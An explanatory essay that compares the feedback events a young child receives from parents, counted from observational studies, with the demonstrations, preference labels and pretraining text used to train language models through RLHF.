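# Counting the feedback a child receives against the preference labels used to train language models

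## What is being counted on each side, and why?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude train their models in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model behaves by giving it example answers to imitate and marking the model's own answers as better or worse. Writers on AI often liken post-training to a child's moral upbringing, since parents also set examples, praise and correct. How far the likeness holds depends partly on the amount of feedback, which can be counted on both sides. For a young child, the count is how often adults correct or praise them, and for a model, it is how many judgements its answers receive.

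In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a program resembling a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind directly. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper that takes up his proposal, notes that Turing traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and that he thought reward and punishment were only part of the education. On his account, a count of rewards would leave out some of what forms a mind.

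Recent authors draw closer parallels between raising a child and training a model. *Value Internalization* (2024), a study of how learners adopt the values of the people around them, puts those who rate a model's answers "in a caregiver-like role". *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment (making a model's conduct fit human goals and values) as the counterpart of socialisation in the family and at school. It recommends that developers control a model closely at first and then relax that control, as parents do. A commentary from the Cosmos Institute assigns parenting styles to companies. It describes OpenAI as setting rules and teaching manners, and Anthropic as beginning to ask what kind of person the child is becoming.

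Steven Byrnes doubts that parents have much influence on how children turn out. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he quotes Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who think AI will be easy to control. They wrote that adults shape children with role models, rewards and punishments, and that these crude tools work strikingly well. Byrnes answers that the success is due mostly to drives that evolution put in children. If he is right, a count of parental corrections measures a minor cause of children's behavior.

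Suppose the likeness does hold well enough to argue from. It then supports two opposite conclusions about quantity.

One argument is that a model gets too little guidance to acquire values. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, come closest to making it. They argue that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values the text carries, and that post-training then adds a coating ("lipstick on a pig") that users can get around with a clever prompt. They would rewrite the pretraining corpus as the experiences of a single narrator, ordered from simple to complex, so that the model learns values from the start. Their complaint is mainly that guidance comes late, and they give no count and report no experiment. But calling post-training a coating implies that it is thin as well as late, which is partly a complaint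 about amount. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, an essay that collects considerations on both sides, gives a reason to worry about the amount: a reward carries very little information, and a program that starts from nothing needs tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games well. If values took as many samples to learn, people could never write enough labels.

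The opposite conclusion is that a model gets enough guidance, perhaps more than a child does. The main premise comes from Pope and Belrose: parents can influence a child's learning only from outside, whereas a developer can engineer the learning process itself. If crude tools are enough for most children, precise ones applied at least as often should be enough for models. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* adds that a capable model may need very little guidance, because once it can understand exactly what "be intent aligned" means (roughly, try to do what your overseers want), the instruction contains hardly any further information.

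Both conclusions depend on a number that their supporters leave out, and on an assumption about how much a single correction teaches, which counting can't establish.

### One prompt through the stages of training

In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses a prompt that illustrates the whole process: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." He sent it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in February 2025. One poem was in neat rhymed couplets, and the other had looser rhymes and a remark about the fish's three-second memory.

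A model fresh from pretraining has processed a great deal of verse and no doubt some facts about goldfish, but it has not yet been trained on any judgment that one continuation is better than another. It will continue the prompt with whatever text its corpus makes likely, which might be a poem or a second request, as though the prompt were one item in a list of writing exercises. Aydin and colleagues describe the product of this stage as a very powerful auto-complete.

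Post-training usually begins with *demonstrations*. A person writes a decent answer to a prompt, such as a poem about a goldfish, and the developer trains the model to produce that answer, word by word, when given the prompt. The training objective is still prediction, but the text to predict is now an answer somebody chose. Over many prompts, the model learns to answer requests instead of extending them. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning.

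The next kind of feedback is *comparisons*, also known as preference labels. The model writes two goldfish poems and a person picks the better one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons are attractive because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert says developers resort to them because they also work when there is no correct answer, as with a poem. Some interfaces collect only a thumbs up or down. The one Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so the rater had to favor one answer. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the judgement to one chosen answer and one rejected answer before training on it.

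People cannot read every poem the model will write during the next step, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This *reward model* takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

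Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Each score combines everything the rater cared about (rhyme, wit, tone, length) into one number.

Then *reinforcement learning* starts. The model writes a new goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and the training program changes the model so that high-scoring poems become more likely. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the reward arrives at the end of the answer, yet the model has to learn to choose early words that lead to a high final reward. The whole procedure, from comparisons to rollouts, is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares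 it to conditioning a mouse in a maze, and says it remains the basis for getting human values into models even though developers have added other techniques.

One such addition is *AI-generated feedback*, in which another model replaces the human rater. The developer gives this judge the two poems and a principle written by people, such as that the better poem is the one a small child would enjoy. The judge's choice goes into the data as a person's would, even if no person has read the poems. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) describes these judges as proxies for human judgement. The principles can be long. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised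 and reinforcement learning.

A last kind of signal, the *verifiable reward*, needs no judge. If the prompt demanded a goldfish poem entirely in lower case, a few lines of code could check whether the answer complied, though not whether the poem was good. Similarly, an answer to a mathematics problem can be checked against a known answer, and a piece of software can be run against a test it must pass. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists this kind of training after instruction tuning and preference tuning.

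### The feedback event

Comparing the feedback a child receives with the preference labels used to train a language model requires a common unit. The unit here is the *feedback event*, one occasion when a response to something the learner did marks it as better or worse. Examples include a father saying "no" when his daughter pulls the cat's tail and a rater choosing between two poems a model wrote.

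The definition excludes instructions and demonstrations because they don't respond to something the learner has done. "Don't touch the oven" is an instruction if the child is nowhere near the oven. A demonstration might be a poem by someone else that the developer gives the model. Demonstrations need a separate count, and the closest equivalent at home is a parent showing a child how to do something. Some comparisons are borderline because raters may be judging answers that a different model wrote. Counting them anyway slightly inflates the model's total.

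Even with a definition, a count can easily be off by a large factor. In the cat example, the father says "no", then "gentle", then lifts the girl's hand away, and when she strokes the cat properly he says "that's nice". Developmental psychologists call an episode in which a parent tries to change a child's behaviour against the child's will a *discipline encounter*. Someone counting discipline encounters would get one, someone counting attempts to stop her would get three, and someone counting feedback events would get four. Researchers who count encounters and researchers who count single remarks could therefore observe the same family, agree on what happened, and publish figures that differ several-fold.

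Preference data has the same trouble. Instead of showing a rater two goldfish poems, a developer may show several and ask for a ranking. A ranking of $k$ answers yields

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four poems give 6 comparisons and nine poems give 36, all from one sitting with one prompt. The pairs are not independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing new. Nine poems can stand in 362,880 different orders, and picking out one of them takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers' worth of information, roughly half of what 36 separate judgements could carry. A developer who reports pairs will seem to have collected far more human judgement than one who reports rankings.

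The remedy is to compare matching units. A ranking should be compared with a discipline encounter, since each is one episode that can hold several judgements, and a pair should be compared with a single remark or gesture. If a source reports only episodes or only single judgements, converting one to the other is an assumption and has to be labelled as one. A comparison counts once, no matter how many times training uses it. An eight-point rating also counts once, although it records how much better the chosen answer was as well as which answer was chosen.

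### The counting rules

The count for the child runs roughly from the first birthday to the fifth. Before age one, an infant understands little of a prohibition. By five, children typically judge hitting to be wrong even where no rule forbids it, so much of whatever moral learning takes place has already happened. Once school starts, teachers and classmates also give feedback, and a count of parental feedback would miss more and more of what the child receives.

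Researchers who observe families usually report rates per hour. Multiplying an hourly rate by 20,800, the number of waking hours in four years, gives the total for the window. This assumes 100 waking hours a week, or 5,200 a year, a figure from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, two American psychologists who recorded talk in family homes.

That convention is probably too high. A hundred hours a week is 5,200 a year, but a toddler who sleeps twelve hours a day is awake for only 4,380, so the standard figure is about 19% too large for her. An error of that size might matter if the totals on the two sides are close, but not if they differ by a factor of ten. A more serious weakness is that the multiplication assumes the rate an observer recorded with a parent in the room also holds while the child plays alone or is at nursery, and that a rate from one age holds at others.

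On the machine side, human judgements, machine judgements and automatic checks stay in separate columns. A reward model can score as many rollouts as the developer will pay to compute, but every score derives from the comparisons used to train the model. Adding scores to comparisons would therefore count the same human judgements repeatedly. *Value Internalization* proposes that social feedback trains an internal source of reward in the learner, which continues to reward and penalise behaviour when no caregiver is there. If that is right, the child has something like a reward model too, and a fair count that included every score on the machine's side would also have to include every private feeling of guilt on the child's, which nobody has recorded.

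Hearing language is also different from being corrected. A child hears many words that don't judge anything she did, and their counterpart is pretraining text. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* makes the same distinction. It compares language models trained on large collections of speech to children with the same models after additional training on caregivers' feedback, to test whether the feedback improves grammar beyond what the speech alone achieves.

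Counting words and corrections separately hides a difference in timing. A child receives both together, often from the same person at the same moment. RLHF starts with a model that already writes fluently. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* instead gives corrective feedback to a model while it is still learning the language.

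## How often is a young child corrected, disciplined and praised?

Mothers in one group of middle-class American homes stepped in about ten times an hour to stop or criticise what a toddler was doing, according to *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016). Observers spent two and a half hours in each of 26 homes when the child was 14 months old, then returned to 24 of the families at 19 months and 22 at 24 months, for a total of 72 visits and 180 hours. The families lived in a metropolitan area in the western United States, and 77% of the caregivers had a college degree. Every child had an older sibling under eight, who stayed for the visit, and the observers timed each visit to include a meal.

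Dahl asked the mothers to carry on as if nobody were there. The observer filmed from a distance and logged each occasion when the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or judged an act to be bad. Research assistants who did not know Dahl's hypotheses then watched the footage and sorted the occasions by what was at stake. This was not always clear from the film. For example, a mother might keep the child away from a cabinet without the observer knowing what was in it. The observer telephoned the mother afterwards to ask about such occasions, which were typically 30% to 40% of the total.

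The total was 1,861 situations, or 10.3 an hour. This excludes some rarer kinds, such as quarrels over who owned a toy, which together made up about 6% of everything the assistants sorted. Including them would raise the rate to about 11 an hour.

| What was at stake | Situations | Share | Child complied at once | Child had already finished a forbidden act | Mother compromised or gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
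| Harm to others | 120 | 6.4% | 59% | 33% | 2.5% |
| The child's own safety | 699 | 37.6% | 42% | 7% | 7.0% |
| Inconvenience | 1,042 | 56.0% | 46% | 10% | 10.3% |

Very little of this correction was about morals in the narrow sense. More than half was about spilled food, mess and breakable objects, and most of the rest was about climbing on furniture or putting things in the mouth. Hitting, biting or kicking led to a correction once every ninety minutes on average. The victims were siblings in 43% of these cases, parents in 40% and pets in 17%. Five of the 26 infants had no such incidents while an observer was there.

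Two counts of a child's feedback could be compared with a model's preference labels, and one is about sixteen times the other. If most of a developer's comparisons concern whether a poem is good, the child's total should be the larger count, which includes corrections about spilled food. If the question is only how often the learner hears that hurting people is wrong, the smaller count is the right one, and the developer's labels need to be filtered the same way.

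The corrections about harm were also more forceful. In these situations, 90% of commands were direct ("Don't hit your brother"), against 76% where the child's safety was at stake and 73% where the problem was inconvenience. Mothers held back or moved the child more often, and they tried distraction in only 4% of cases, compared with 11% for the other two types. The possible injuries were on average worse in the safety situations, so danger does not explain the difference. Dahl thinks the extra insistence helps children see that a rule against hitting differs from a rule about crayons. If so, counting every "no" equally leaves out some of what the child learns from. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations, with no significant difference between the three types.

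In about 10% of all situations, the child had completed a forbidden act before the mother intervened. In the rest, she intervened while the child was still reaching, climbing or heading for the stairs. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward comes after the model has completed its answer. Interrupted acts still count as feedback events, because reaching for a hot pan is something the child did and "no" marks it as bad. Counting only completed acts, to match the way models are graded, would remove about nine-tenths of Dahl's total.

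### From encounters to single attempts

Each of Dahl's situations is close to what developmental psychologists call a discipline encounter. Under Martin Hoffman's definition in *From Discipline to Internalization* (2000), an encounter begins when the child's behaviour departs from what the parent wants, and ends when the child complies, the parent gives up or something else interrupts. In Hoffman's 1963 study of preschoolers, the average encounter took two to three attempts, though one took 17. The children complied in over 80% of encounters, similar to the rate Schaffer and Crook found in 1980.

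Dahl's compliance figures of 42% to 59% look much lower because they measure the child's response to the mother's first intervention. By the end of the situation, mothers had compromised or given way in no more than about 10% of cases of any type, and Dahl coded the remaining outcomes as compliance. That is consistent with Hoffman's "over 80 percent", though Dahl's compliance may include cases where the mother physically enforced it, such as by carrying a one-year-old away from the stairs.

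The two sets of results can also be used to check each other. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability $p$ of working and that the mother keeps trying until one does. The average number of attempts is then $1/p$. Averaging Dahl's compliance rates, weighted by how common each type was, gives $p \approx 0.45$, so

$$\frac{1}{0.45} \approx 2.2 \text{ attempts per encounter,}$$

which is inside Hoffman's range. The model is crude. Some mothers do give up, and a fifth "no" in an angrier voice may work better than the first, or worse. Still, it makes Hoffman's two to three a reasonable multiplier for turning encounters into single attempts, even though his children were older than Dahl's.

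Dahl's data also put loose limits on the multiplier. The mother took between 1 and 27 separate actions per situation, and the first five actions in each situation made up 75% of all actions. Each situation contributes between one and five actions to that 75%, so the average number of actions per situation must be between about 1.3 and 6.7. A multiplier of two to three is within those limits, but so is one twice as large.

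Popular writing on childhood also includes the claim that parents of children aged two to ten try to change their child's behaviour every six to nine minutes. The blog post *empathic education* (2011) repeats this claim, adds a rate of once every 11 minutes at 12 to 15 months, and names no source. The six-to-nine-minute figure probably came from Hoffman's book, because the wording closely follows his definition of a discipline encounter and his chapter argues that such encounters matter partly because they are frequent.

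The observations behind this figure are harder to identify. *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old* (Minton, Kagan and Levine, 1971) is a likely candidate. It describes 90 firstborn white children observed at home with their mothers on two occasions, and reports that most of the interaction studied consisted of mothers prohibiting mild misdemeanours. But the abstract gives no interval in minutes, and all of the children were 27 months old, so the study could not support a claim about ten-year-olds in any case. The figure roughly agrees with Dahl, since six to nine minutes between encounters means 6.7 to 10 an hour, but this is weak support because the figure remains untraced, and the totals later in this section do not use it.

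Counting all of a mother's commands gives a higher rate. In *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers at home with their firstborn children, aged about 14 months, in six 40-minute sessions each. The mothers gave a command every two minutes on average, or 30 an hour, which is three times Dahl's rate for children of nearly the same age. Most of the commands were prescriptions, which tell the child to do something. Under the counting rules used here, an instruction is feedback only if it responds to something the child has done. Counting every command as a correction would triple the child's total through a change in definition alone.

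### Praise and other approval

Dahl's observers recorded only interventions against what the child was doing. The main source on approval is the research of Hart and Risley, whose convention of 5,200 waking hours a year is already part of the counting rules. *The Early Catastrophe* (Hart and Risley, 2003), an article in the magazine of the American Federation of Teachers, describes how they recorded 42 families for an hour every month. They began when the child was seven to nine months old, so that the family would be used to them before the child started talking, and stopped when the child turned three. They then spent six years transcribing, coding and checking the 1,318 observations before they saw any results.

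They counted *affirmations*, or encouraging words, and *prohibitions*. In the 13 professional families, the average child heard 32 affirmations and 5 prohibitions an hour. In the 23 working-class families the figures were 12 and 7, and in the six families on welfare they were 5 and 11. Together, the two kinds of feedback averaged between 16 and 37 remarks an hour, depending on the group. The groups differed mostly in affirmations, which varied more than sixfold, while prohibitions roughly doubled from the professional families to the families on welfare.

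The welfare figures come from only six families, so one unusually stern or warm household could shift the average noticeably. With about 31 recordings per family, they still draw on roughly 190 hours of observation, as much as Dahl's whole study. All six families were African American, while only one of the professional families was, so class and race are hard to separate. Other research supports the direction of the difference in prohibitions. Minton and colleagues found that mothers who had not attended college were markedly more prohibitive than those who had.

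Hart and Risley heard only five prohibitions an hour in the professional families, which is surprisingly low. Most caregivers in Dahl's study also had college degrees, and the mothers intervened in 10.3 situations an hour. If they made two to three attempts in each situation, that would be 21 to 31 attempts an hour, around five times the number of prohibitions Hart and Risley heard.

Several differences between the studies probably contribute. Hart and Risley counted words, whereas Dahl's observers also counted actions, such as a mother silently lifting her child off the couch or holding out a toy as a distraction. "Put the phone down" stops the child without any word of disapproval, so it may not have counted as a prohibition. Dahl's visits always included an older sibling and a meal, which give a toddler more chances to get into trouble. Without a set of recordings coded both ways, we can't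 tell how much each difference matters. For now, the rate of correction in educated American homes is uncertain by a factor of about five, mainly because researchers count different things.

Affirmations include more than praise for good behaviour. Hart and Risley were studying how children learn to talk, and an encouraging word may well respond to something the child said. A father who answers "that's right, a doggy" is approving the child's choice of word, not moral behaviour. Such remarks are still feedback events, but they aren't evidence of how often a child hears that sharing is good. There is no breakdown of affirmations to match Dahl's breakdown of corrections.

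Parents' diaries are another source of data on praise. For *Discipline in context*, Lawrence and Smith (2009) interviewed caregivers from 100 New Zealand families with children under five, then asked them to keep a diary on three days within two weeks. Each day, parents ticked which of 21 listed techniques they had used. Fifty-one diaries came back. On an average day, 76.6% of parents ticked verbal instruction, 59.5% praise, 58.8% a verbal warning, 45.1% distraction and 28.2% time out.

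These percentages are somewhat too low. They appear to use all 51 families as the denominator on every day, although only 50 parents filled in the second day and 39 the third. The praise figure corresponds to 91 ticks out of a possible 153, but dividing by the 140 daily forms that parents completed gives 65%. The same correction raises warnings to about 64%.

Even at 65%, a third of the forms record a day without any praise. That is hard to reconcile with Hart and Risley's recordings, where even the least affirming group, at five affirmations an hour, would reach 70 in a fourteen-hour waking day. It is possible that New Zealand parents praise much less, but more likely that people don't notice most of the approving things they say, or don't think of them as discipline when filling in a form about it. In their interviews, Lawrence and Smith found that many parents who described rewarding good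 behaviour with hugs and kisses did not regard this as discipline. A tick also covers the whole day, whether the parent praised the child once or fifty times, so such diaries show which methods are common but can't be converted into a rate.

They are more useful for rare and memorable events. In the interviews, 41% of parents said they had smacked the child, but on any given diary day fewer than 3% ticked any single smacking item. Some parents probably under-reported smacking, since New Zealand abolished the use of force to correct children in June 2007, about six months into the interviews. Even so, the gap suggests that physical punishment accounts for almost none of the feedback events in these families, whatever its effect on the child.

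### Yearly and four-year totals

Multiplying Dahl's rate by the standard year gives

$$10.3 \times 5{,}200 \approx 54{,}000 \text{ situations a year.}$$

For harm to others, 120 situations in 180 hours is two every three hours, and

$$\frac{120}{180} \times 5{,}200 \approx 3{,}500 \text{ a year.}$$

The four-year totals are simply four times as large.

| What is counted | Per hour | Per year | Over four years |
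|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in which a mother intervened (Dahl) | 10.3 | 54,000 | 214,000 |
| Of these, harm to others | 0.67 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| Single attempts, at Hoffman's 2 to 3 per situation | 21–31 | 107,000–161,000 | 428,000–643,000 |
| Affirmations and prohibitions, professional families (Hart and Risley) | 37 | 192,000 | 770,000 |
| Affirmations and prohibitions, working-class families | 19 | 99,000 | 395,000 |
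| Affirmations and prohibitions, families on welfare | 16 | 83,000 | 333,000 |

Hart and Risley did the same multiplication. They estimated that a child in a professional family heard 166,000 encouragements and 26,000 discouragements a year, while a child in a family on welfare heard 26,000 encouragements and 57,000 discouragements. By the age of four, on these figures, the first child would have heard 560,000 more encouragements than discouragements, and the second 125,000 more discouragements than encouragements. Two children could therefore each receive several hundred thousand pieces of feedback and form opposite impressions of how they were doing.

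Adding the rows for Dahl and for Hart and Risley together would count spoken prohibitions twice. A combined estimate can instead take approvals from Hart and Risley and corrections from Dahl. The 32 affirmations an hour in professional families plus 21 to 31 corrective attempts makes 53 to 63 feedback events an hour, or 1.1 to 1.3 million over four years. This is close to the highest estimate the evidence supports, because it combines the highest approval rate recorded here with the more generous way of counting corrections, and assumes that both rates hold through every waking hour until the child is five.

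### How far the totals move

The four-year totals are extrapolated to 20,800 hours of early childhood from only 180 hours of observation in Dahl's case and about 1,300 in Hart and Risley's. The hours that researchers observed were probably not typical.

An observer's presence could bias the results in either direction. A mother on film may praise more and snap less than usual, but she may also hover and stop the child from doing things she would normally let pass. Parents told Lawrence and Smith that an audience, for instance at the supermarket, made it hard to stay calm and consistent, so being watched does seem to change how people discipline. Dahl kept his observers at a distance and Hart and Risley gave families months to adjust, but neither reports measuring how well this worked.

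Observers also miss events, which can only lower the count. Dahl trained his observers until they logged 80% of the events that the main observer logged, and the research assistants later examined only the logged events. If the observers missed one in five events throughout, the real rate would be about 12.9 situations an hour, and the four-year total would rise from 214,000 to 268,000.

Siblings account for many of the corrections about harm but few of the total. Excluding the 43% of harmful acts aimed at a brother or sister reduces the four-year count for harm from about 14,000 to 8,000, but reduces the count of all situations by less than 3%. This assumes that an only child would not hit someone else instead. It also ignores other effects of having a sibling, since a mother with two children has less attention for each but more quarrels to settle. Japanese survey data suggest that siblings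 may lead to more discipline overall. In *Factors Associated With Family Member’s Spanking of 3.5-year-old Children in Japan*, a survey of about 70,000 families, the published counts imply that 36% of children without siblings were never spanked, compared with 27% of those with siblings. Siblings may not be the cause, because one-child families may differ from larger ones in other ways.

The hours when the child plays alone or is at nursery reduce the totals more. Nursery staff correct children too, but each adult divides her attention among several. If an attentive adult is present for half of the child's waking hours, and the rate is zero for the rest, every total halves. Half is only an illustration, since neither Dahl nor Hart and Risley measured the rest of the day. A child at home all day with a watchful grandparent would be close to the full figure.

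The rate of correction also changes with age. *Is It Time for “Time-In”?*, a pilot test of a child-rearing technique, summarises earlier research showing that parents respond to misbehaviour more and more often over the first year, and that the frequency of correction keeps rising in toddlerhood. What happens later is less clear. According to Dahl, harmful behaviour rises in the first half of the second year and declines over the following years, which should leave less to correct. Yet the older preschoolers in the New Zealand study were more likely than the younger ones to receive negative sanctions. Dahl's last visit was at 24 months and Hart and Risley stopped at three years, so neither study measured a rate for ages three to five, which is half of the window from one to five. If the rate halved on the third birthday, the four-year total would fall by a quarter.

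The next table applies each of these changes to Dahl's figures separately, then combines all those that lower the total. It also includes the correction for a toddler who sleeps twelve hours a day, which cuts the waking year to 4,380 hours.

| Assumption | All situations, four years | Harm to others, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's rates in every waking hour | 214,000 | 14,000 |
| Observers missed one event in five | 268,000 | 17,000 |
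| No sibling to hit | 208,000 | 8,000 |
| Twelve hours of sleep a day | 180,000 | 12,000 |
| An attentive adult for half of waking hours | 107,000 | 7,000 |
| Rate halves at the third birthday | 161,000 | 10,000 |
| All four reductions together | 66,000 | 2,500 |

In homes like the ones Dahl visited, a child has between 66,000 and 268,000 discipline encounters in four years. Each encounter includes two to three attempts, so the total is roughly 130,000 to 800,000 attempts. Only 2,500 to 17,000 of the encounters are about harming someone. The adjustments behind these ranges are guesses about what a reasonable person might assume, so the ranges are not confidence intervals. The lower ends are probably nearer the truth, because only a very unusual household would keep up the mealtime rate of correction from waking to bedtime for four years.

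All of this evidence comes from American families who agreed to let researchers into their homes. Evidence from elsewhere is thin, and much of it concerns whether parents hit their children, which doesn't yield an hourly rate. According to *Physical discipline as a normative childhood experience in Singapore*, between 81% and 94% of children, depending on age, had parents who reported using at least one form of physical discipline. Most of those parents said they used it "once in a while" or "sometimes". In the Japanese survey, 62.8% of respondents said that a family member "sometimes" spanked the three-and-a-half-year-old, and 7.9% said "always", but the survey doesn't show how many spankings "always" stands for. Surveys like these also leave out ordinary verbal correction, which makes up most of what Dahl and Hart and Risley counted.

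Anthropologists have described communities where even ordinary verbal correction is scarce. Dahl cites Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit families and noted that they rarely corrected very young children's misbehaviour explicitly. He also cites similar reports of adults indulging small children among the Aka of central Africa and Sinhala families in Sri Lanka. These accounts give no hourly rates, but an observer following Dahl's instructions might have logged very little correction in such a home, and the total would then be small even when multiplied over all the child's waking hours.

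These reports are a bigger problem for the comparison with language models than any of the adjustments above. Dahl calls the prohibition against harming others an indispensable part of any social group. If that is right, children in these communities presumably learn it too, with far fewer explicit corrections in their early years than an American toddler gets. So tens of thousands of corrections a year may be normal in California but more than a child needs.

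## How much language does a child hear, and how much of it responds to the child?

By the age of four, an American child may have heard about 45 million words in a professional family, 26 million in a working-class family or 13 million in a family on welfare. These totals come from Hart and Risley, who counted words in the same recordings that gave them their rates of affirmation and prohibition. The average child in the three groups heard 2,153, 1,251 and 616 words an hour respectively, and the totals multiply these rates by the standard 20,800 waking hours. The difference between the highest and lowest totals became famous as the "30-million-word gap", and led American public campaigns to urge parents to talk more to their babies.

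Hart and Risley acknowledged that their totals might be too high by half, but thought they could not be wrong by a factor of ten. Most of the later argument has been about the gap. Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019) tested it in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, using home observations of 42 children aged 18 to 48 months in five American communities. In *Language Does Matter*, their reply to critics, they say that their findings did not support the gap under Hart and Risley's own definition, and that it disappeared under wider definitions of what a child hears, which included talk by several caregivers and by bystanders.

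The critics, Roberta Golinkoff and four other psychologists, replied in *Language Matters* (Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues, 2019) that children learn language from good-quality speech addressed to them, so adding overheard speech to the count misses the point. Science News' *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all* points out that the new sample also had no professional families, so it could not test the widest part of the gap. Hart and Risley's sample had only six families at the poorest end. Douglas Sperry suggests in Edutopia's *New Research Ignites Debate on the ‘30 Million Word Gap’* that an African American mother in a housing project may well go quiet when a stranger comes to record her.

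Dailey and Bergelson (2021) combined 19 studies in *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses*. According to the summary in *Socioeconomic Variations in the Frequency of Parent Number Talk*, children in the highest-status families heard over 500 more words an hour than those in the lowest-status families. That is about a third of Hart and Risley's difference of 1,537, but it comes to more than 10 million words over 20,800 hours.

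All-day recorders can measure speech without an observer in the home. In *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, some families spoke fewer than 4,000 words to a baby in a day and others more than 35,000, with no meaningful difference by the mother's education. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* reports that a difference had appeared by that age because the less educated families had begun to talk less. At the two extreme daily rates, a child would hear about 6 million or 51 million words over four years. Those totals exaggerate the spread, since few families are that quiet or that talkative every day. So Hart and Risley's totals look like a reasonable range for children in rich countries, even if income explains less of the variation than they thought.

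### Speech to the child and speech around the child

*Changing language input following market integration in a Yucatec Mayan community* counts an utterance as directed if the speaker addresses the infant, or a group that includes the infant, and counts everything else as overheard. Coders judged this from the speaker's gaze, the grammar and content of the utterance, and how near the speaker was.

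By this kind of measure, adults in some small-scale societies say very little to young children. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* compares figures for the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru with those Casillas and colleagues obtained for Tseltal Maya children in Mexico and children learning Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea.

| Community | Speech to the child (minutes per hour) | Other speech the child could hear (minutes per hour) |
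|---|---|---|
| Tseltal Maya | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Yélî Dnye | 3.1 | 35.9 |

The Tseltal figure is at most a third of comparable estimates for the United States and Canada, according to *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*. It also rests on a small sample. Researchers picked nine random five-minute clips from one day of recordings for each of ten children, according to *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages*. Those seven and a half hours of audio contain about 27 minutes of speech to the child. But the clips came from throughout the day, so they avoid the main weakness of Dahl's visits, which always included a meal.

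These figures are in minutes, but comparing them with a text corpus requires word counts. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* also cites the number of utterances addressed to toddlers, which was 55 an hour in a Yucatec Mayan community and 605 an hour in Chicago. The parents in Hart and Risley's study used roughly four words per utterance. At that length, the Yucatec children would hear about 4.6 million words addressed to them in four years, and the Chicago children about 50 million. The conversion is rough because four English words may correspond to more or fewer words of Yucatec Maya.

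Whether the lower figure is right depends on how much children can learn from speech meant for others. Golinkoff told Edutopia that young children cannot pick up much from it because "you have to know more language to be able to do that." Tseltal infants are evidence against this claim, because they understand many words even though their mothers carry them on their backs for most of the first year and rarely address them. If overheard speech counts in full, a Tseltal child hears nearly seven times as much language as the figure for directed speech alone.

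People addressed 3.9 minutes of speech an hour to a Shipibo-Konibo child, and 1.8 of those minutes came from other children, so counting only parents' speech would miss almost half of it.

A language model's pretraining text is more like the speech a child overhears than the speech addressed to the child, because people wrote almost all of it for one another and not for the model.

### Against a pretraining corpus

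In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank sets a soft upper limit of a million words a month on what people say around a child, or 60 million by the age of five. His lower limit is a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million words.

Frank puts GPT-3's training data at 500 billion tokens and, based on a leak, that of one company's later model at 3.6 trillion. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so a corpus contains more tokens than words. The tokenizer in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) produced 1.95 tokens per word, and the table below assumes two. Large models usually split words less often, so this assumption is more likely to understate the models' lead than overstate it.

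| Human learner | Words heard or read | GPT-3's corpus, as a multiple | The 3.6-trillion-token corpus, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit at age five (Frank) | 6 million | 42,000 | 300,000 |
| Family on welfare, four years (Hart and Risley) | 13 million | 19,000 | 138,000 |
| Working-class family, four years | 26 million | 9,600 | 69,000 |
| Professional family, four years | 45 million | 5,600 | 40,000 |
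| Upper limit at age five (Frank) | 60 million | 4,200 | 30,000 |
| Upper limit for a reader aged 20 (Frank) | 400 million | 600 | 4,500 |

The word-gap dispute hardly matters at this scale. Using the highest estimate for a young child instead of the lowest changes the ratio by a factor of ten but leaves it in the thousands.

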